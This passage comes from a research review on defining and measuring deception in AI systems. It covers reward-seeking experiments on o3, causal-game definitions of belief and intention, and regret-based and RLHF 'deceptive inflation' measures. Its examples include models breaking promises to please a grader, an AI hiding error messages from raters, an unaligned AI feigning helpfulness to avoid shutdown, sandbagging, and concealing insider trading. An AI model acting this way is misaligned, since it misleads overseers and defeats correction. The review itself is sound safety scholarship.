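Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act as well as talk. If two statements in a conversation conflict, it is not obvious which one expresses the model's belief, but the model's actions can settle this. For example, if an agent tells its user that no backup of a file exists and then restores the file from that backup, it would be hard to argue that the agent believed what it said. Smith and colleagues think that researchers could in principle identify strategic deception in AI systems, as they have in some animals, but that the test cases so far are not clear enough.

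### Changing a belief to find the motive

We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and use that to infer its beliefs from its actions. We are often unsure of both a language model's motives and its beliefs. MASK assumes the motive and measures the belief. Researchers can also do the reverse, giving a model a belief and inferring its motive from what it does.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use this approach to find out whether models do what their developers want or what they think will score well. During training, an automated grader scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that cares only about the score behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want. To separate them, the researchers proceed as follows:

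1. They write two sets of realistic documents. One says that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other says the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies a coding task that forces them to choose between finishing it and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

If the model follows the grader, it should break the promise more often when it believes that the grader rewards finishing. If it follows the leadership, it should do so less often. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

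| Version | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also ran tests on coding style, using documents about the grader's preferences, such as one kind of loop over another. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed much less. In another experiment, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version.

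Højmark and colleagues train beliefs into the model because it may not believe an odd claim in its prompt, or may recognize the claim as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treats a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sides with the user. They also prefer not to rely on what models write in their reasoning. In some of their evaluations, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted to please it without mentioning it. Smith and colleagues say that a written plan to deceive is usually clear evidence of deception, but agree that the absence of one does not show honesty.

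Smith and colleagues cite research in which training on documents sometimes failed to change a model's belief, especially when the claim was implausible. This matters less when the two copies of the model behave very differently, because copies whose beliefs had not changed would have behaved alike. A small difference is harder to interpret, since the model may not care about the grader or may not have believed the documents.

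Højmark and colleagues define a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader internally, but they test for this by measuring how its behaviour changes. The behaviour is enough if beliefs are useful descriptions, but on the representational view it is good evidence for an internal state that researchers would still have to find. The test also does not show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

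Breaking a promise differs from deceiving someone, but the method could be adapted to test for an intention to deceive. We could train one copy of the zoo's chatbot on documents saying that customers believe whatever they hear about the animals, and another on documents saying that customers check every claim and complain about false ones. If both copies keep advertising mammoths, the claim is probably a habit, like the dog's whining. If only the first copy does, the claim depends on what the chatbot expects customers to believe. Someone who sees intentions as useful descriptions would then have a strong case for calling the claim deceptive. A sceptic could accept the result without attributing an intention to the chatbot, but would still need some way to describe how the two copies differ.

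## How do causal games define deception for a trained policy?

In definitions of deception based on causal games, what an agent believes and intends depends on what it would do if it knew more, or if it were sure to get what it wanted. These definitions generalize the idea of comparing two copies of a zoo's chatbot, one that expects trusting customers and one that expects sceptical ones. If the copies say different things, that is evidence of an intention to deceive.

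In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli took this approach because they found "no overarching theory of deception for learning agents in games". Sahbane and colleagues, who trained the sender in the war game, use a version from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by the same three researchers and Tom Everitt.

### A game drawn as a graph

A structural causal game is a graph with three kinds of variable. Nature settles the chance variables, agents choose the decision variables, and each agent tries to make its own utility variables as high as possible. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. The war game needs five variables:

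- **the sender's strength**, a chance variable with no arrows into it;
- **the sender's move**, a decision with an arrow from strength;
- **the receiver's move**, a decision with an arrow from the sender's move but none from strength;
- **the sender's payoff**, with arrows from strength and both moves;
- **the receiver's payoff**, with arrows from strength and the receiver's own move.

The theorist specifies how every variable except the decisions depends on the variables that point to it. The agents' policies specify this for the decisions, and the graph is then an ordinary causal model. We can intervene on it by fixing a variable's value and recalculating everything downstream.

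In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on whether we make it before or after training. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these as pre-policy and post-policy interventions. Suppose we make the receiver hold back no matter what it sees. If we do this after training, a sender that learned to defend when weak will keep defending, because its policy no longer changes. If we do it before training, the sender will learn to retreat when weak.

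*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses pre-policy interventions to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time, so it goes right. If someone usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse had time to learn this, it would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

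By this standard the trained sender is not an agent either, because its two probabilities stay fixed whatever happens to the receiver. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that the agent is usually the training process, not the trained policy. Similarly, they say that a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different one had they known the heater would do that. So when we say that the trained sender intends something, we are describing the policy together with the training that produced it.

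### Belief and intention without looking inside

Under the behavioural definition, an agent **believes** a proposition if it acts as it would have after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. For example, a driver who takes an umbrella from the car believes that it is raining if she would also have taken it after seeing rain, but would have left it after seeing a clear sky. The definition does not refer to her internal states, so applying it does not require finding an internal marker of truth.

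The definition of **intention** goes back to *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which starts from the idea that someone who acts to bring about an outcome would not have acted if the action had made no difference to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would do so, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

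To make this exact, we need a reference policy π′ that the agent could have followed instead of its actual policy π. Let U be the agent's payoff, and Y a set of outcomes that π brings about. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y guaranteed]

and no smaller set would do. In words, once somebody guarantees Y, the agent has no reason left to prefer its own policy to the reference policy.

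Y can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would plant it to kill either of them alone, so he would refrain only if both deaths were guaranteed without it. The condition that no smaller set would do excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also defined intending a particular outcome, and their 2018 definition picks out the best outcome that the agent considers possible. Suppose a video app earns most when a user falls asleep with the app still playing, but the app can't influence whether the user falls asleep. The definition wrongly implies that the app intends the user to fall asleep, and that it does not intend people to watch the addictive videos it picks for them. Ward and colleagues correct this by letting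 an outcome be guaranteed in only some circumstances, and in as few as possible, so that an agent intends an outcome only where its own choice makes a difference.

### The three conditions

Sahbane and colleagues combine these definitions. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if

1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
2. the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false;
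3. the sender does not believe the proposition.

In the war game, the proposition is that the sender is strong. The sender always defends, and the receiver attacks only those who retreat. The reference policy is the honest one, under which the sender defends only when strong. These are the sender's average payoffs, with a third policy that will matter later:

| Sender's policy | Receiver attacks those who retreat | Receiver never attacks |
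|---|---|---|
| always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| honest | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Against the ordinary receiver, always defending earns more than honesty. If the receiver were certain to hold back, honesty would earn 3.0 and the sender would do better to switch to it. The sender therefore defends in order to avoid attack, so the first condition holds. Under Ward and colleagues' refinement, the sender intends to prevent an attack only in the rounds when it is weak. An honest sender already escapes attack when it is strong, so guaranteeing that the receiver holds back when the sender is weak is enough to make it switch.

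The second condition also holds in those rounds. When a weak sender defends, the receiver does not attack. It would have done the same if it had observed that the sender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the sender was weak. By the behavioural definition, the receiver therefore falsely believes that the sender is strong.

The third condition holds because the sender defends whatever its strength. It would not have acted differently had it observed that it was weak, so it does not believe that it is strong. (The paper has "weak" instead of "strong" here, an obvious misprint.) But by the same reasoning, the sender does not believe that it is weak either, although it observes its strength in every round. Under this definition, we can attribute a belief to an agent only where the belief affects what the agent does. To show that the sender knows it is weak, we would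 need another decision that depends on its strength, such as whether to call for reinforcements.

The third condition is therefore as weak as Carson's, and weaker than the traditional one.

### Training senders not to deceive

Because these conditions refer only to policies and payoffs, a program can check them. Sahbane and colleagues used such checks to test two ways of training a sender not to deceive.

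They tried both on the war game and on a guessing game. In the guessing game, the sender sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and names a number to the receiver, who then bets on the true one. The sender gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Even if the receiver knows this, it should bet on the number the sender names, because that number is the true one nine times in ten.

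With **path-specific objectives**, the engineers delete the arrow from the sender's move to the receiver's move during training. A sender in the war game then gets no reward for influencing the receiver, so it learns to take whichever action it prefers, which is the honest policy.

**Shielding** leaves the graph alone and screens the policies:

1. Start with a policy known to be safe and use it as the reference policy.
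2. Look for a policy that earns more.
3. Check the new policy against the reference policy in every possible state. Reject it if it deceives in any of them, and otherwise adopt it as the new reference policy.

| Training | War game | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| no safeguard | deceives, highest payoff | deceives, highest payoff |
| path-specific objectives | best honest policy | does not deceive, but learns nothing |
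| shielding | best honest policy | best honest policy |

Path-specific objectives fail in the guessing game because the sender gains utility only by influencing the receiver. Without the arrow, the sender does equally well with every policy, and the receiver gets no information. The method prevents an agent from teaching or persuading as well as deceiving. In the war game, honesty lowers the sender's utility by 0.1 a round with either method.

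Sahbane and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it has considerable limits. Each game lasts one step, and a person can work out the best policies by hand. The receiver's policy stays fixed, so the sender never faces a receiver that learns to distrust it. The check covers every possible state, which is easy with two states in the war game and six in the guessing game but might be impossible in a realistic problem. The researchers suggest checking a random sample of states instead, which could miss a rare deception. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody has shown that shielding reliably finds a good policy.

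### An earlier definition without intention

A year earlier, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, had tried to do without both belief and intention. They define an incentive to deceive, which a sender has at an equilibrium if three things are true:

- **It influences the receiver.** If the sender switched to some worse policy and the receiver responded optimally, the receiver would act differently.
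- **It does so only through what the receiver doesn't know.** If we add an arrow that lets the receiver see the hidden fact, the influence disappears.
- **The truth would change the receiver's behaviour.** At this equilibrium, the receiver acts differently from how it would act if it saw the fact.

The main example has the same structure as the war game. An AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned, and a human must decide whether to shut it down without knowing which it is. Both kinds of AI prefer to stay on, so both behave helpfully and the human never shuts either down. She would shut down the unaligned AI if she could identify it, so that AI has an incentive to deceive her.

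The 2022 definition covers more cases than the later one. In another example, an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault. It is rewarded for accuracy, so it reports coordinates too precise for a human to understand instead of simply saying whether the diamond is there. Under the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive, even though it gains nothing from the human's confusion. The later definition's three conditions exclude this case because the AI would still prefer to report the coordinates, which earn the reward, even if the human's guess were fixed in advance.

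Under both definitions, an agent can deceive someone about a fact it doesn't know. Suppose an AI wants to prevent any nuclear launch and can withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. If an incoming attack is less likely than not, a human without the report will not launch, so the AI withholds it. If the report would have warned of an attack, the human acts as though there is none, which is what the AI wanted, and the AI does not believe that there is none. This meets all three conditions for deception.

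Ward and colleagues see the breadth of the 2022 definition as both a strength and a weakness. Showing that a system has no incentive to deceive in this broad sense gives us a strong guarantee. But the definition applies only at an equilibrium, which learners may never reach. We can check the three conditions for any pair of policies, including those halfway through training.

### When a bet counts as a belief

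The behavioural definition of belief can attribute to people beliefs they don't hold. Someone who buys fire insurance does what she would do if she knew that her house was going to burn down, and she would not buy it if she knew that the house was safe. By this definition, she believes that her house will burn down. But she thinks a fire is very unlikely, and buys insurance because the loss would be so large.

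This problem doesn't appear in the war game because the receiver there acts on whichever state it considers more likely. But suppose that, in the version where 60% of senders are weak, the sender neither defends nor retreats but openly offers to pay the receiver 0.5 for holding back. The receiver now expects 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 from holding back and 0.6 from attacking, so it holds back. It would also have held back if it had known that the sender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known that the sender was weak, because attacking would then earn it 1 instead of 0.5. Under the definition, it therefore believes that the sender is strong, even though it gives this a probability of only 40%.

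If the sender makes the offer regardless of its own strength, the other conditions also hold. The sender pays only to avoid attack, and would keep the money if it were sure of being spared. So a weak sender that makes this offer deceives the receiver, even though the offer is open and the receiver learns nothing from it about the sender's strength.

The problem arises because the sender has to intend the receiver's *decision*, rather than the false belief as in the traditional definition. If we measured belief separately, we could exclude the payment by requiring that the sender's conduct raise the receiver's confidence in the falsehood or keep it from falling. But we would then need the receiver's posterior or some internal test of what it believes, and the behavioural definition is attractive because it needs neither.

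### Compared with what?

Which outcomes an agent counts as intending also depends on the reference policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

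Comparing the agent's choice with every alternative can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a philanthropist can fund a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics or one with 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values schools and clinics equally, so he picks the first. If the 5 schools were guaranteed either way, he would switch to the second programme for the extra clinic, so the definition implies that he intended only the schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, the definition implies that he intended both the schools and the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing with a natural default, a socially expected action, or both, and accept that people may disagree about which is appropriate.

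Suppose the reference policy in the war game is always retreating instead of the honest policy. If the receiver never attacked, always retreating would earn 2.1 on average, still less than the 2.9 from always defending. The sender would not switch, so by the definition it does not intend to avoid attack and does not deceive. A shield that used these averages and started from always retreating would therefore allow the deceptive policy. It would catch the policy if it compared payoffs separately for each state, because a weak sender that knows it will not be attacked gets 3 by retreating and 2 by defending.

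Honesty is the obvious reference policy for judging whether a sender is dishonest, but using it requires knowing what an honest sender would do. This is easy in the war game because each type of sender has a preferred action. The honest policy would be harder to identify for a language model that writes advertisements.

### Who draws the graph?

All of this assumes that we have the right graph. Even the choice of variables can change what an agent counts as intending. In a version of the trolley problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner analyse, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the graph has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, that person intends the death.

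Kenton and colleagues describe a mistake that is harder to spot. Other researchers had proposed keeping a recommender system from manipulating its users by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user, instead of real clicks. In the graph, no arrow ran from the user's later opinions to the system's reward, so the system seemed to have no incentive to change those opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from records of how past users reacted to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would change, and so would the policy the system learns. The system therefore adapts to how it influences people, which the original graph doesn't show.

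Kenton and colleagues therefore propose working out the graph from experiments, although someone still has to choose its variables. The experimenter changes how one variable works, holds the others fixed, lets the system adapt and checks whether its policy changes. They prove that this finds the right graph under assumptions including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can make any change needed.

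The agents may also be wrong about the graph or disagree with each other about it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption that everyone knows the same correct game. (A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a similar kind of graph.) In the paper's example, a human who already knows an AI's abilities tests whether the AI reports them honestly. The AI thinks that the human is testing for dangerous abilities and can learn about them only from its report. A highly capable AI therefore pretends to be weak to be deployed, and the human rejects it for lying.

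The AI's report deceives the human in the AI's version of the game, but in the real game the human has no false belief, so the AI has only tried to deceive. To conclude this, we have to judge the AI's intention using its own graph and the human's belief using the real one. Foxabbott and colleagues represent both graphs, along with what each player thinks the other believes, much as in a hypergame.

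### Inputs that a network never had

To find out what the receiver believes, we need to know what it would do if it could see the sender's strength. But a trained receiver in the war game has only one input, which records whether the sender defends or retreats, so we can't tell it that the sender is weak. We can use the payoffs to work out what a rational receiver would do, but the trained receiver may not be rational. We could also add an input for strength and retrain, but that would give us a different network.

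Intention raises the same difficulty, because the trained sender cannot see whether the receiver has changed. We can compare 3.0 with 2.9 for the sender, but we could do the same for an untrained sender whose random starting values happened to make it always defend. That untrained sender would satisfy all three conditions before it had learned anything. It is like the rock that happens to fit the pipe, and we can exclude it by requiring that training would have produced a different policy in different circumstances.

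A frozen policy can still respond to changes that it observes, so Ward and colleagues give a purely behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when it observes that the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the definition agrees with the payoff comparison if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and departs from the reference policy only when it gains by doing so.

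Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

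We can show a language model almost any change by describing it in the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped when the user said "banana", and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. By the behavioural test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". GPT-4 acted differently when the user already had the knowledge, so by the definition it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach the user to make it. Or it may have recognized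 them all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named C-4.

The added sentence was meant to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave the model information about the text's subject. Interventions made in words generally have this problem. Smith and colleagues point out that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a sentence such as "the customer will believe you" might change the role the model plays as well as the outcome it predicts.

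### What later researchers have kept

Some later work on language models keeps the idea that deception influences a receiver but leaves out intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), which uses signalling games and draws on Ward and colleagues' work, defines deception as misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, usually to the deceiver's benefit. It leaves out intention because researchers have not settled whether attributing intentions to these models is useful. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Among Us, cites causal-game definitions but measures deception by its effect on the outcome, treating it as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes.

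Accidents are harder to exclude if a definition of deception does not require intention. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it, which looks deceptive. An intention test excludes this system because its behaviour does not adapt to what anyone believes.

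One of Shkolnikov's experiments is close to the step in the 2022 definition that lets the receiver see the hidden fact, though he does not use causal games. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each played a trader who had acted on a secret tip about a merger. The trader's manager then asked whether the trader had received inside information. In one version she already knew, and in the other she did not. Before each model answered, Shkolnikov measured how strongly it favoured concealing the tip. When the manager did not know, this preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, a difference that a habit of denying everything would not produce.

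The effect was 59 and 25 points when Shkolnikov framed the question positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when he framed it negatively. He also varied whether concealing the tip would keep or lose the trader's profits, which is closer to a test of intention. But his checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood what was at stake, so he could not say whether they concealed the tip to keep the profits.

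## What other definitions have been proposed for trained agents?

A definition of deception that leaves out intention needs another way to tell deception from an ordinary misunderstanding. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai et al., 2024) uses harm to the listener. It defines a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have done better without hearing from the speaker at all.

### Worse off for listening

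This definition does not depend on whether each statement is true, because true statements can mislead and false ones can help. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), gives examples from house sales. A buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly conclude that it has many bedrooms. A seller who falsely calls a small house big may bring the buyer's estimate of the number of bedrooms closer to the truth if the house has many.

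The formal setting is a conversation of one or more rounds. The speaker knows the state of the world and sends messages. The listener updates its beliefs, using its own assumptions about how the speaker behaves, and then does whatever looks best. The speaker may not know those beliefs and assumptions, and observes only what the listener does. (Technically, the speaker faces a partially observed Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters.) The listener's **regret** is

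regret = (expected reward from acting on its prior) − (expected reward after hearing the speaker),

added up over all rounds. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The printed formula subtracts in the other order, which must be a slip, since the text calls positive regret deceptive.)

Suppose Sam is selling a house on a noisy street and Luca has to decide whether to view it. A viewing is worth 2 to Luca if the street is quiet and −1 if it is noisy. Sam says that the street is quiet, and Luca believes it. The verdict depends on what Luca thought beforehand:

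- If he gave "quiet" a probability of 20%, he would have stayed at home and got 0. Now he goes and gets −1, so his regret is 1 and Sam is deceptive.
- If he gave it 50%, he would have gone anyway. He gets −1 either way, so his regret is 0 and Sam is neutral.

A lie still seems deceptive when the victim was already about to make the mistake. Abdulhai and colleagues' definition can count it as deceptive, because they let the reward stand for anything the listener cares about, including accurate beliefs. Sam's claim makes Luca's belief less accurate in both cases, so regret about beliefs is positive in both.

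To see which version matches ordinary judgement, the researchers showed 50 people ten exchanges from each of three situations and asked how deceptive the speaker was. The table gives the correlation between each measure and people's ratings:

| Situation | Regret about outcomes | Regret about beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
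| nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People cared more about what the listener ended up believing than about how much worse off the listener was as a result. The combined measure did best, which is expected because its weights were fitted by regression. But it still explains little of the variation in people's ratings of the nutrition advice.

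A more basic problem is that regret about beliefs uses the prior as its baseline. Under any definition with this baseline, a seller who stays silent about a failed product test does not count as deceptive, and regret about beliefs even classifies the seller as altruistic. The model also assumes that the speaker knows the state, which rules out honest mistakes. Language models make many honest mistakes, and a listener can regret those too.

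*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses a more demanding baseline, the choice of a listener who could see through the speaker. Suppose Luca, who is going to the viewing anyway, asks whether the street is quiet, and Sam replies that the best bakery in town is five minutes away. Luca learns nothing from this, goes to the viewing and loses 1. A shrewder buyer would have noticed that Sam avoided the question and stayed at home. Luca's regret is 0 compared with acting on his prior, but 1 compared with the shrewder buyer. To use this baseline, one must decide how shrewd the imaginary buyer should be, much as the FTC must decide which consumers are reasonable.

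### Tracking beliefs through a conversation

The 2025 follow-up keeps only the part about beliefs and applies it to language models. Two models talk to each other, one of which has private facts about, say, a house or a charity. A language model then estimates what the listener believes about each fact. The listener's error is the sum of the distances between these beliefs and the truth, so a listener who is certain and wrong about two facts has an error of 2. The new measure, **belief misalignment**, is

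(error at the end − error at the start) / (number of messages from the speaker).

In one conversation, a worker asks for a donation to a charity that, in this version of the task, has not yet helped 100 children and lacks a dedicated team. The worker mentions neither fact and talks mainly about a community kitchen the charity will open in Kenya. The donor gives $1.50 of a possible $2. A language model that judged each reply separately found none of them deceptive, but belief misalignment was 0.25 because the donor's false beliefs rose from two to four during the conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that belief misalignment detects deception by omission.

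The detailed record doesn't support this. The donor believed from the start that the charity had helped 100 children and had a dedicated team, so the score subtracts these errors. The two new errors appeared only after the final reply: that the charity had high administrative costs, which makes it look worse, and that it was *not* planning the kitchen, even though the worker had described that plan at length. The model's estimates of the donor's beliefs were most likely wrong. In any case, a measure that subtracts the starting error cannot detect a speaker who only maintains a false belief the listener already held.

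In a nutrition example, the patient wants to eat more protein but rejects other ways of gaining energy, such as exercise. After the first reply, which discussed only protein, the estimate of what the patient *believed* would work was identical to the list of what the patient *wanted* to do.

Despite these problems, the measure agreed well with people's judgements. Twenty people rated 60 conversations, and their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79. The three measures that relied on a judge's view of each reply had correlations between 0.58 and 0.67. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved, whether towards the truth or away from it, had a correlation of 0.74. With only 60 conversations, the difference of 0.05 between this measure and belief misalignment is weak evidence that accounting for direction improves agreement with people's ratings.

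The researchers also report that language models deceived in about 26% of replies without being told to. This figure matches the average of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts across the four tasks, so it seems to come from the older method. The judge's prompt asked whether each reply was *intended* to deceive, so the verdicts again rely on a notion of intention that the researchers did not measure.

Instruction tuning, the usual training that makes a model follow requests, had mixed effects. It cut one Llama model's belief misalignment score from 0.44 to 0.13 in nutrition advice, but raised a larger Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in house sales. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. When the researchers used belief misalignment as a penalty in training, the score for house sales was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The model trained with the penalty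 did somewhat worse at its task, with a reward of 0.40 instead of 0.53. Since the test used the same measure as the training, we don't know whether people would find this model more honest.

### Work that looks better than it is

Many companies train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when these raters see only part of what the AI did.

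In their model, every complete sequence of events has a true value. A rater sees only a log of it, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief. Raters usually prefer whatever looks better to them, and more reliably when the difference is large. For a policy π, let

- J(π) be its average true value;
- J_obs(π) be its average value as raters see it;
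- E⁺(π) be the average amount by which raters overestimate it, counting underestimates as zero;
- E⁻(π) be the average amount by which they underestimate it, counting overestimates as zero.

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows **deceptive inflation** if both E⁺ and J_obs are higher, meaning that raters overestimate it more and it looks better to them. It shows **overjustification** if both E⁻ and J are lower, meaning that the AI corrects an unfavourable impression but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

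Their main example is an AI that installs a driver and then tries to install a program that needs it. Suppose the driver is worth 1 and the program another 10. A failed attempt costs 5 if the log shows it, and 6 if the AI has suppressed the error message. The attempt succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, and so values the sequence at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The AI has three main options:

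| Policy | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| stop after the driver | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Training favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation compared with logging them. Training stops favouring this only if the rater, on seeing a short log, assigns a probability above 5/6 (about 83%) to a hidden failure.

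Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose an attempt succeeds only one time in ten, so the AI should stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. An open attempt is worth only −2.5 on average, but it still looks better than stopping. The AI therefore learns to make attempts it should not make, which is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong, as long as the same events always produce the same log. If a policy looks best to raters but is not best, and is compared with one that is best but doesn't look it, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the overestimates minus the underestimates:

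J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), its E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both.

The researchers tested the example with simulated raters, and the AI switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. In four further tests, they gave the training process a correct account of what the rater could see and believed. This produced the best policy in three tests, though the researchers attributed one of these results to luck. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors because the rater's choices gave too little information to show how much the rater minded.

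Deceptive inflation depends on raters not knowing the policy. Once the AI in the example always makes an attempt, a short log always means a hidden failure, and a rater who knew this would stop rewarding short logs. More generally, J_obs equals J if raters know the policy and reason perfectly. They may still misjudge a particular log, but their errors average to zero.

Unlike the three conditions in Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, the definition does not test whether the AI hides errors *in order to* influence the rater. It can apply even to an AI that tampers with nothing. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, and an optimistic rater assumes that it happened. The AI learns to skip the installation and still get credit for it.

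The definition also covers only overestimation. A model that deliberately fails a test to conceal its abilities makes its evaluators underestimate it, so it does not show deceptive inflation. To apply the definition, we need to know the true value of what the AI did, which raters of complicated work cannot easily judge.

### Benefit in place of intention

*AI Deception*, the November 2025 survey, takes the sender's benefit as the mark of deception, as many biologists do for animal signals. In its setting, a sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if

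1. the action benefits the sender, actually or potentially;
2. the action is rational, at least by some limited standard, given what the receiver believes;
3. the receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's.

The survey also defines *sustained* deception, in which a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that benefits the sender.

The main reason for setting intention aside is that it is hard to measure. Researchers often rely on the reasoning a model writes before answering, but nobody has established that this text reveals a real intention. They can measure the effects of a signal without settling that question. The survey also criticizes definitions based on false statements, which miss misleading truths and cannot separate deception from honest error, and game-theoretic accounts, which assume full rationality and overlook deception that arises as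 a by-product of training. It still treats intention as essential where a model's goals are openly hostile or its written reasoning suggests a plan.

The best test of the definition is a model that invents references. If it does so because it can't look up the real ones, this is an error. If an invented reference happens to impress a user, the error has become useful, but it is still an error. According to the survey, it becomes deception when three things are true:

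- the model invents references more often when doing so benefits it more;
- it does so repeatedly in similar situations;
- experiments show that the inventions change what users believe and do, to the model's benefit.

These tests are more useful than the definition. Suppose a chatbot accurately tells a customer that a supplement is unproven, and the customer takes this for modesty and buys it. The chatbot was trained to increase sales, so the purchase counts as a benefit. The customer's action makes sense given what he believes, and his belief conflicts with whatever the chatbot has in place of a belief. All three of the definition's conditions hold, although the chatbot misled nobody. The tests would exclude this case unless the chatbot had learned to use such wording because it increases sales.

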